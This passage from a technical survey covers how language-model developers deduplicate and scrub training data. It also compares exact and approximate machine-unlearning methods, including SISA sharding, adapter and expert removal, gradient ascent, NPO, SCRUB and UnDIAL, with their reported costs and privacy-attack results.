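Deduplication is now routine among developers who describe their data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model whose developers removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages. The first stage left 12.7 billion documents, and the other two reduced these to 9.7 billion. To keep the near-copy stage manageable, the developers divided the documents into 32 parts and searched each separately, so that search would miss near-copies in different parts. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) compared documents by meaning as well as wording and removed 11.6% of its tokens, giving memorisation as one reason.

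Developers who search very large datasets for copies have to compromise, and may delete too much or too little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes accepting some false positives, which are deleted documents that were not really copies, and sometimes skipping the detailed comparison for highly repetitive groups and very long documents. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a single-pass search for near-copies across tens of billions of documents, and a tool for repeated passages that can either delete every occurrence or keep one. Deleting every occurrence would leave no copy that could be exposed, but would also remove text that the developer may want.

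Scrubbing is much more modest. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, used patterns to replace e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify computers on the internet). The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind *Apertus* (2025) did the same for e-mail addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. Neither description mentions a tagger for names, which would take a lot of computation to run over hundreds of terabytes. The Apertus team also left mathematics and code unscrubbed, because the patterns too often matched things that were not personal data.

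It is harder to say what other developers do. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. All 14 fully open releases met their criteria for describing how the developers processed the data, but only 10 of the 27 releases that published the weights without the data did. A developer that doesn't describe this work may still have done it, but outsiders can't tell from the documentation.

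The Apertus team went further than most in honouring website owners' opt-outs. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and the team applied the files as they stood in January 2025 to everything collected since 2013. It therefore also excluded older pages from sites that had opted out in 2024. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The team also trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves a random subset of tokens out of the prediction task so that the model does not learn to predict every token of a passage it might otherwise memorise word for word.

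Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, kept both measures for the next version and excluded the earlier crawls of sites that had opted out since. But they continued training from the finished weights of the first version instead of starting from scratch, and the first version had been trained on pages whose owners had not yet objected. If an owner opted out between the two versions, the site is absent from the new data, but the weights may still contain what the first model learned from it. Removing it completely would have meant repeating the original run of 15 trillion tokens.

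## Making deletion cheaper than full retraining

Few developers can afford to repeat a whole training run for every deletion request. Exact unlearning means producing a model by a process that never used the forget set, the examples to be removed. Full retraining does this, but a developer can do it more cheaply by organising the training beforehand so that each example affects only one part of the model. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer discards or retrains that part and keeps the rest. This method doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Because the resulting model is equivalent to a retrained one, the method is also subject to the onion effect.

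### Sharded training

The standard method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

1. The developer divides the training set at random into S equal shards, so that each example is in exactly one of them, and divides each shard into R slices.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard. Training starts on slice 1, continues on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on until it covers the whole shard. Before adding each slice, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment.
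3. The shard models exchange no information during training. To classify a new input, the developer runs all of them and takes a majority vote or averages their predicted probabilities.
4. To delete an example, the developer removes it from its slice, loads the checkpoint saved before that slice joined the training, and continues from there. The other shard models stay as they are.

Suppose the hospital uses 20 shards of 50 slices each, and the 34-year-old's record is in slice 30 of shard 7. The hospital goes back to the checkpoint it saved after slice 29 and retrains model 7 from there without her record. The other 19 models never used her record, so they don't need retraining. The result meets Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning, which requires the models left after a deletion to follow the same probability distribution as models trained without the example. Differential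 privacy does not meet this definition, because it limits an example's influence without reducing it to zero.

Sharding saves the most time. One deletion requires retraining on only 1/S of the data, so retraining is 20 times faster with 20 shards. Slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the last stages of training cover the most data and every deletion repeats them. Slicing doesn't reduce accuracy if developers adjust the number of epochs, but they have to store a checkpoint for every slice of every shard.

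### How many shards a batch of deletions affects

The saving shrinks when a developer handles several deletions at once. A random deletion misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, 5 deletions affect about 4.5 shards on average, 20 affect 12.8, and 100 affect 19.9. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletions as shards, or about 60 deletions for 20 shards.

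They measured the speed-up on several data sets, in each case deleting about 0.003% of the examples.

| Data set | Deletions | Expected shards affected (of 20) | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 classes) | 4 | 3.7 | 8.01× | 16.7 points |
| Purchase (shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
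| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The speed-up falls as the number of deletions rises, much as the formula predicts. The loss of accuracy comes instead from having few training pictures per class in each shard. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so each of 20 shard models trains on only about 64 of them, while an SVHN shard model trains on about 3,000 per class. The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. Averaging the shard models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the average ImageNet loss from 16.1 points to 11.8.

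Starting from a network already trained on public data helps more. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-trained network to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, the model lost about 4 points of top-1 accuracy and less than 1 point of top-5 accuracy. The guarantee covers only the CIFAR-100 pictures, since deleting an ImageNet picture would mean retraining the original network.

Sharding therefore suits occasional requests. Bourtoule and colleagues cite work by Google that puts deletion requests at around one per million records. A list of vulnerable points is far longer. Deleting the 2,435 vulnerable images in Pollock and colleagues' training set of 25,000 would affect all 20 shards. Even with 1,000 shards, it would affect about 910, and each shard model would have only 25 images to train on.

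Developers can reduce retraining by grouping likely deletions together before training. Those 2,435 images would fit into two of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this in which they sorted examples by the probability of a deletion request and filled each shard until it reached a set number of expected requests, which put likely deletions in a few small shards. In a simulation with users from three countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also warn that people whom a model serves badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data, and that grouping this data could make the model's predictions for them less fair.

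This approach works when the developer can predict who will request deletion, for example from the country they live in. A list of vulnerable points normally comes from auditing an already trained model. A developer who has the list before training could leave the points out, so grouping them makes sense only if the developer wants to use the data until someone objects.

### Deletions chosen by auditing the model

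SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the trained model, a condition that *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes explicit. Requests chosen by auditing the model violate this condition.

Suppose the hospital has many pairs of nearly identical patients. If both members of a pair are in the same shard, each hides the other's effect on the model and the audit flags neither. If they are in different shards, the audit flags both and the hospital deletes them. Nearly all the surviving pairs are then in the same shard, whereas a new random split into 20 shards would separate 95% of them. The split still reflects the deletions, so the shard models differ from those the hospital would have got by starting again without the deleted records.

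*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* proves that SISA can give a guarantee against deletion requests that depend on earlier releases if the developer draws each shard independently of the others, so that a record can be in several shards or none. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even this is not enough. Someone who knows how the requester chose the deletions may still be able to identify a deleted record from the model released afterwards, because which records remain depends on which were there before. By that argument, full retraining has the same weakness. The paper proposes preventing whoever chooses the deletions from learning a target's identity from earlier releases. Auditing a released model reveals such identities, so a developer should audit and delete before releasing anything.

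### Removable parts of large models

Training 20 separate large language models is too expensive, so more recent methods use one shared base model and confine the removable data to small added parts. The deletion guarantee then covers only the data used to train those parts, not the base model's training data.

#### Adapters that the developer can switch off

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a finished model and trains while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common type, each layer gets its own small matrices. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) uses these in a method called S3T. The method trains the adapter in the last layer on slice 1 of the training data, the one before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on, so the third adapter depends only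 on the first three slices. If someone in slice 3 withdraws, the developer switches off the third adapter and all those trained after it, which requires no training.

A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has three working adapters. After a second deletion, from slice 2, the best copy has two working adapters. The model gets gradually worse until the developer retrains it. Training more orders than there are slices does not increase the expected number of deletions the system can handle.

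S3T initially loses little accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest loss in the language-model tests was on a test of truthful answers, where a smaller Llama 2 model scored 43.0% with S3T and 46.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

In a test on CIFAR-10, handling 1,000 deletion requests was 2.8 times faster than with SISA and 25 times faster than with full retraining. The 25-fold saving assumes that the developer retrains after every request, so it would not apply to a developer who has the whole list at once and retrains only once.

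#### One set of weight changes per person

*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove a single user's data or a single document from a fine-tuned model. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each user's data, adds all the resulting weight changes to the base model and discards the separate versions. To delete a user's data, the developer repeats that user's fine-tuning exactly and subtracts the resulting weight changes. Repeating it exactly requires the user's data, the same random seed, and identical software and hardware.

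Merging hundreds of sets of changes makes them interfere. With 200 fictional authors, the merged model assigned an average probability of only 0.09 to correct answers about them. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, raised this to 0.94. Before training, it assigns each weight a random direction, up or down, and each user's fine-tuning can only move the weight in that direction or leave it unchanged. The developer records which weights moved for each user in a list called a mask, and applies only those changes when serving that user. Each mask depends on only one user's data, so deleting one user's data leaves the other masks valid.

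Kuo and colleagues report that SIFT-Masks needs up to 250 times less computing than retraining when 500 users are deleted one after another. Ordinary retraining would process users' data sets about 125,000 times in total, while SIFT-Masks would do so about 500 times. For a single deletion, SIFT-Masks took 20 training steps, compared with up to 800 for retraining on everyone's data together. The advantage shrinks when many users are deleted at once, because the computing SIFT-Masks needs grows with each user deleted.

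SIFT-Masks also needs more training and storage before any deletion. Training for 500 users took 10,000 steps instead of at most 800, and the masks took up as much storage as about 16 copies of the model. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning where users' data differed a great deal, but less accurate on programming questions, where users' data were similar and a shared model benefited from all of them.

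#### Modules from separate data owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole organisations. Each layer of its mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses which experts process each token. The developers first train a public model. Each data owner then trains one expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the public model, and hands over only the resulting weights. If an owner withdraws, the developers remove its expert and the matching row of the router.

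Training the public model, which has 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens took three days on 512 GPUs. Each owner then trained on 50 billion tokens. The table compares models built from public data plus collections of mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
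| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

The modular model scored less than 4 points below one trained on all the data together with twice the computing. It also takes more computing to run, and a version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much per token as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

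The version of FlexOlmo that scored 47.8 does not guarantee exact removal. After merging, the developers tuned the whole router on public texts that resembled each owner's private data, chosen by a classifier trained on that private data. If an owner leaves, its data still slightly influences the other owners' rows of the router. Without this optional tuning, FlexOlmo scored 46.7, and removal is exact.

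Without retraining, FlexOlmo can remove only an owner's entire collection. A hospital could withdraw all its letters at once, but to delete one patient's letter it would have to retrain its expert. An expert can also leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents, made ten attempts per document, and counted a document as extracted if any attempt matched it at least 90%. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model that had continued training on the mathematics data, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% from the public model, which had not been trained on them. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

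### Skipping points with little influence

A developer can also save work by skipping examples that barely affected the model, as Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose in *When unlearning is free*. They rank training examples by influence, which is how much including an example in the training set changes the chance of a correct prediction. They then drop the lowest-ranked examples from the forget set (the examples to be deleted), and sometimes from the retain set (the rest of the training data), before running a method that edits the model's weights.

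Dropping low-ranked examples from both sets cut the running time by up to half. When the forget set was a whole class of CIFAR-10 pictures, shortening only that set reduced the average time by 14%, from 145 to 124 seconds. Computing the ranking can take far longer than the time it saves. The slowest ranking took about seven hours on one GPU, and it would take over a thousand such runs to save that much time. Recording the size of each example's gradient (the weight change it would cause) during the original training adds almost no computation, and it worked better than some of the slower rankings.

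Kleiman and colleagues support the proposal with a retraining test. With their best ranking, they could leave about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images out of training, and the new model classified those images almost as well as before. In a separate test, membership inference attacks on the edited models were right about 50% of the time, whether or not they had skipped low-ranked examples during editing.

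The onion effect is a problem for this proposal because an influence score applies only to the data set on which the developer computed it. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to delete both copies of a duplicated record. Each copy may score low because the other is present, and if the hospital skips both, the model keeps whatever it learned from the record.

In the onion-effect experiment by Carlini and colleagues, about one safe-looking image in 200 became identifiable after the most vulnerable images were removed. Skipping only the lowest-ranked examples would probably be safer, since borderline images are the most at risk.

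Kleiman and colleagues' attacks could not have detected a change of this size. If the attack went from guessing at chance on one image in 200 to identifying it with certainty, its average accuracy would rise by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and their margin of error was about one point. They also used an unlearning competition's score, which estimates leakage for each example but combines the estimates into a single figure. A proper test of the proposal would measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate on the skipped examples, before and after other examples are removed.

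Egger, Bitar and Urbanke (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection*, design the model so that many examples can be deleted exactly without retraining. They replace a network's last layer with a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. They train the earlier layers on a core set of 20,000 of the 60,000 pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. About 39,500 pictures affect neither part, so deleting them requires no retraining. Deleting a picture that affects only the last layer requires retraining only that layer. Accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 90.4% for a model trained on all the pictures.

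The method has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the core set by training on all the pictures 100 times, so a deleted picture may have affected which others were chosen. The core pictures are also the ones that most often lay near the boundary, so they are probably the ones an audit would flag. When one of them is deleted, the method retrains only the last layer, so the removal is not exact.

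Even when a deletion leaves the model unchanged, it can make it easier to infer that someone else's record was in the training data. Suppose patient A's record helps to fix the boundary of a support vector machine and patient B's record is the next closest. Training without A would move the boundary only as far as B, but if B were deleted, training without A would move it much further. Deleting B doesn't change the released model, but an attacker who knows about the deletion can be more confident that A was in the training set.

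A developer who skips deletions should therefore recompute the scores whenever it removes other examples, and delete any skipped example whose score has risen. This requires keeping data that people have asked it to delete.

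## Unlearning by editing the trained model

A developer who did not prepare for deletions before training can still edit the finished model's weights. This is called approximate unlearning, and it usually means training the model a little longer with a different loss.

### What the edited model should resemble

Training a model twice on the same data gives slightly different weights, because a random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. There is therefore no single retrained model to copy, only a range of models that retraining could produce. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition, which dates from 2021. For every set R of possible models,

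Pr[edited model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how much difference the definition allows. Let R be all the models that diagnose the 34-year-old correctly, and suppose retraining without her record produces such a model 40% of the time. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the edited model must diagnose her correctly between 24% and 64% of the time. With ε = δ = 0 it must do so exactly 40% of the time, which is exact unlearning.

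Some methods have proven values of ε and δ. They typically add noise while fine-tuning on the retain set, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it. For the popular algorithms below, ε and δ are unknown, so developers have to rely on tests.

The edited model doesn't have to get the forgotten examples wrong. Suppose models trained on the 34-year-old's record give the right diagnosis a probability of 99.8%, and models trained without it give 73%. A good edit lowers the probability to about 73%. Lowering it to 2% goes too far, and Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that an unusually large error can itself reveal the deletion.

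### Removing examples and removing knowledge

The definition covers only the influence of the listed examples, but many papers use "unlearning" more broadly, for example to mean removing a model's knowledge of how to build a weapon. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the narrower task untraining, which aims for a model like one trained without the forget set. They use "unlearning" for the broader task of producing a model like one trained without any example of the fact or ability in question, including examples the developer never found.

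The same forget set can call for very different edits. If the hospital untrains ten routine diabetes records, the model should hardly change, because thousands of similar records remain. If the hospital wants the model to know nothing about diabetes, those ten records are only a sample of what it must remove. A method that does one job well may do the other badly. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted data in which untraining methods worked when the developer had found every corrupted example but failed badly when the developer had missed some.

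Some edited language models reportedly no longer produce the target sentence but still give the same information in other words. This is a failure if the aim was to remove the fact, but it may be correct untraining if the model could have learned the fact from other documents.

Removing the influence of vulnerable training points is untraining, although most of the literature calls it unlearning. The forget set, meaning the examples to untrain, is usually clear for a classifier but may not be for a language model. For example, a patient's address could appear in ten letters, of which the hospital finds three. Untraining those three would leave the influence of the other seven.

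### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent, which researchers working on classifiers often call NegGrad, runs training in reverse on the forget set, taking steps that raise the loss. It needs only the model and the forget set, and it minimises

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y for the input x. This loss has no lowest value, because log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero.

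Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show how gradient ascent ruins a model. In a simple classifier, the gradient for an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. The gradient is small while p is high and reaches full size as p approaches zero. The weights then keep moving away from their original values at a steady rate, even though the model has already forgotten the example. The researchers call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, a language model's general abilities fell quickly to zero and its answers became gibberish.

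The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time:

L = L_GA + average over the retain set of −log p(y | x)

The second term is the ordinary training loss. Kurmanji and colleagues call the combined loss for classifiers NegGrad+ and found it a strong baseline. The second term delays collapse, but the first still has no lower limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on a benchmark from *TOFU* (2024), which contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. In the 1% case, both versions came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then got much worse. The best step at which to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern, which is a serious problem for a developer who has no retrained model to compare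 with.

### SCRUB

SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced for classifiers, uses two copies of the model. The teacher is the original model and stays fixed. The student starts with the same weights, and training changes it. For each example x, d(x) measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. The student minimises

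α · (average d over the retain set) + γ · (average loss on the retain set) − (average d over the forget set)

where α and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The first two terms keep the student accurate and close to the teacher on the data it should keep, and the last pushes it away from the teacher on the forget set. Optimising everything at once made the loss swing back and forth, so the researchers alternate between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set. They finish with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

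The last term rewards the student for moving as far as possible from the teacher, so SCRUB tends to overshoot. Kurmanji and colleagues correct this by rewinding. They save the model after every epoch and build a validation set of unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. The final model's error on that set shows roughly how much error to expect on examples a model never trained on. They then return to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that level.

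In one test, 100 pictures of a single class were unlearned from a CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker then tried to tell these pictures from unseen ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, not edited | 65.3% |
| Retrained without the pictures | 54.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.7% |
| SCRUB | 78.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% |

Without rewinding, SCRUB left the pictures easier to identify than they were in the unedited model. With a different network, SCRUB overshot less and scored 54.3%, so rewinding made no difference.

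Rewinding should work less well for vulnerable points. It needs unseen examples that resemble the forget set, and the 34-year-old's record is vulnerable because nothing resembles it. If the validation set contains ordinary patients, the target error will be too low, and rewinding will stop at a model that still has her record memorised.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), changes gradient ascent so that it slows down as the model forgets. It adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers, treating each passage in the forget set as a worse answer with no better one. It minimises

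L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the edited model gives to the passage divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting above zero. Each step has the same direction as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r = 1 and the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the passage is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

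In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under negative preference optimization (NPO). When the task in *TOFU* was to forget 10% of the data, NPO with a retain term was the only method that came close to a retrained model and kept most of the original model's abilities. With more weight on the retain term, it worked even for forgetting 90% of the data.

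They counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test comparing the answers of the edited and retrained models gave a p-value above 0.05. A p-value that high means the test found no clear difference, but it used at most 300 questions, and a larger test might have found one. When comparing methods, they also plotted each at the epoch where it scored best, which a developer could find only by retraining.

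NPO still diverges, but more slowly. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a larger collection of BBC news articles. NPO barely changed the model at first, then briefly began to work, and then collapsed.

### UnDIAL

Dong and colleagues' method, UnDIAL, avoids collapse by giving the model a fixed target. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. For each token in the forget set, UnDIAL subtracts a number γ from that token's logit in the original model's output, then converts all the logits into probabilities. The developer fine-tunes the model to match these probabilities, which is called self-distillation because the targets come from the model's own earlier predictions.

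Subtracting γ from the token's logit divides its odds by e^γ. If the original model gave a token a probability of 90%, the target is 31% with γ = 3 and about 0.04% with γ = 10. Once the model reaches the target, the loss cannot fall further, so training longer does little harm.

Dong and colleagues compared the methods on a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights, using passages the model was known to have memorised. Extraction likelihood measures how much the model's continuations overlap with the true text. MAUVE scores how closely generated text resembles human text, with a maximum of 1. Lower perplexity normally means more fluent text.

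| Method | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 17.2 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent, medium | 0.092 | 0.119 | 10.5 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.000 | 0.004 | 3.4 | 0.990 |
| NPO, weaker | 0.114 | 0.685 | 26.5 | 0.077 |
| NPO, stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 | 17.7 | 0.138 |
| UnDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 32.6 | 0.010 |
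| UnDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 65.6 | 0.005 |

The strong version of gradient ascent has the best perplexity even though it produces the worst text, because endless repetition is easy to predict. NPO and UnDIAL are about equally good at halving extraction. For larger reductions, NPO breaks down, while UnDIAL keeps working but produces clearly less fluent text. UnDIAL hardly changed average scores on multiple-choice tests at any strength, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the loss of fluency.

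UnDIAL's target is not based on what a retrained model would predict. If a memorised letter contains "Yours sincerely", UnDIAL lowers the probability of "sincerely" as it would for any other word, even though a model that never trained on the letter would still expect it after "Yours". A variant that lowers the probability of only names and nouns avoids much of this problem and gave a better trade-off. Both versions make the text harder to extract, which is a more modest goal than untraining.

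### Why vulnerable points are a special case

Most tests of these methods use a random forget set, which consists largely of ordinary examples. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, show why this is misleading. They use the memorisation score

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained on all the data] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i]

If the score is close to zero, the original model behaves like a retrained one on that example and is best left unedited. If the score is close to 1, the model gets the example right only because it trained on it, so the edit has to change that answer without changing the model's other behaviour.

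The researchers built forget sets of 3,000 pictures and compared each edited model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and new data. They subtracted each gap in accuracy from 1 and multiplied the results, so gaps of 10, 2 and 3 points would give 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.86, where 1 is perfect. For most algorithms, the score fell as the forget set became more memorised. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests this is because networks tend to learn atypical examples late, after many updates, and may need more steps to unlearn them, which can harm the rest of the model.

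The other factor Zhao and colleagues identified is entanglement, or how thoroughly the forget and retain sets are mixed in the network's internal representation. All the algorithms did worse when the sets were more entangled. Methods that retrain on the forget set with random labels did especially badly, probably because forcing a wrong label on one picture also changes the labels the network gives to pictures with similar representations. *TOFU* shows the same pattern in language models, where knowledge closest to the forgotten authors faded fastest. These comparisons vary the data, so some other property of the data could explain the results. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides a better test by keeping the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed and changing how the model is trained, although this may change more than entanglement.

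The two factors may have opposite effects for vulnerable points. These points are highly memorised, which makes them hard to unlearn, but many are outliers that lie apart from most other examples, which should make unlearning easier. An edit is most likely to disturb the few similar examples that they shield, such as the record of the other young patient with the 34-year-old's disease.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) found that gradient ascent raised the loss on the forget set faster in models that had memorised more. This suggests that memorised examples are easier to unlearn, which seems to contradict the results above. However, the experiment measured how quickly a model loses an example, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the whole model ends up matching a retrained one. A model may well lose memorised examples quickly and still end up far from a retrained one.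 The experiment also increased memorisation by adding noise to the inputs, so it compared different models rather than different examples in one model.

RUM, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, splits the forget set into groups with similar memorisation scores and unlearns each group separately, with whichever algorithm suits it. This improved several algorithms. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) objects that the scores take a lot of computing. A developer who found the vulnerable points with LiRA has already done that computing, and can use the shadow models to see how often models trained with and without each example get it right. For other developers, *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses the model's internal structure to predict, before any unlearning, which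 examples will be hard to unlearn.

### Unlearning after a privacy audit

Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested whether a developer could use unlearning to protect people an audit has found to be at risk. They compared NegGrad, SCRUB and SFTC, which fine-tunes on the retain set while deliberately confusing the model about the forget set. The data sets were CIFAR-10, MuFac (photographs of faces, sorted by age), Purchase-100 (shopping records) and Texas-100 (hospital discharge records). On each data set they trained a small, a medium and a large network, then edited each network for 30 epochs and ran a membership inference attack after every epoch.

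These are the attack's accuracies at the start and end of unlearning for the small networks.

| Data set | Method | Forgotten examples | Retained examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NegGrad | 82.8% → 77% | 82.3% → 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCRUB | 83% → 55% | 83% → 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | SFTC | 62% → 46% | above 80% throughout |
| MuFac | NegGrad | 90% → 48% | 90% → 65% |
| MuFac | SCRUB | 90% → 65% | 90% → 85% |
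| MuFac | SFTC | 85% → 70% | about 85% at both ends |
| Purchase-100 | NegGrad | down 17.5 points | down 7.5 points |
| Purchase-100 | SCRUB | 50% → 54% | 50% → 58% |
| Purchase-100 | SFTC | 63.5% → 60.5% | 63.5% → 62.5% |
| Texas-100 | all three | 55–57%, little change | 56–57%, little change |

Unlearning usually made the forgotten examples harder to identify, but the size of the effect varied greatly. On the large networks, NegGrad changed the attack's accuracy on Purchase-100 by less than one point, and SCRUB did not change it consistently. The final figures also make the methods look better than they are, because they come from models after 30 epochs of unlearning. Tsiolakis and colleagues say that this typically destroys a model's ability to predict, and that they ran it that long to see how the attack changed along the way. After 22 epochs of NegGrad on MuFac, the attack still correctly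 classified about 75% of the forgotten examples, and its accuracy on the retained ones had not yet fallen from 90%.

The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When NegGrad used a rate of 0.00001, the attack was 83% accurate on the forgotten CIFAR-10 examples, more accurate than on the retained ones. The researchers tried many rates and kept those that best defended against their own attack. A developer can do the same, but a rate chosen to defeat one attack may not defeat another.

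SFTC made some retained examples easier to identify, an unwelcome side effect. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the attack's accuracy fell from 50% to 40% on forgotten examples but rose from 42% to nearly 90% on retained ones. Most of that rise was probably a recovery. Accuracy on retained examples was already about 88% at the start of the SCRUB run, so SFTC's first epoch seems to have disrupted the model before further training restored it. The increase looks real on MuFac, where accuracy on retained examples reached 94%, compared with 86% at the start of the SCRUB run. On the medium networks, it also ended higher than at the start of the SCRUB run, by about five points on CIFAR-10 and about six on Purchase-100.

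This probably happens because SFTC trains intensively on the retain set, and extra training on the same examples makes a model more confident about them. Any method with a retain term could have the same effect, although it was negligible with SCRUB. Like the onion effect, it shifts some of the risk to people who did not request deletion.

An attacker who notices that their guesses about forgotten examples are right only 40% of the time can reverse them and be right 60% of the time. An attack accuracy of 40% is therefore no better protection than 50%.

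The study is weak evidence about vulnerable data points. The forget set was 20% of the training data rather than the examples an audit had flagged, so most of it was probably ordinary. The researchers deliberately overfitted the networks, leaving a gap of about 30 percentage points between training and test accuracy, and used an attack with only five shadow models. They also reported only average accuracy, which doesn't show how exposed the most vulnerable people were.

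### Editing selected weights, with or without the forget set

A developer can limit the damage by changing only some of the weights. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes methods including SalUn, which uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the forget set and trains only those, using random labels. Other researchers trace which internal components of a language model store a fact and edit only those. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is practical for commercial models, because every update changes the components and the developer would have to trace them again.

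All these methods except plain fine-tuning on the retain set need the forget set, so a company that receives a deletion request has to keep the data until it has edited the model. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement with their RELOAD method, described in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*.

1. At the end of the original training, the developer saves the gradient of the total loss over all the data.
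2. When someone asks for deletion, the developer deletes their data at once.
3. To edit the model, the developer computes the gradient over the remaining data and subtracts it from the saved one. The loss is a sum over examples, so the difference is the gradient of the deleted data.
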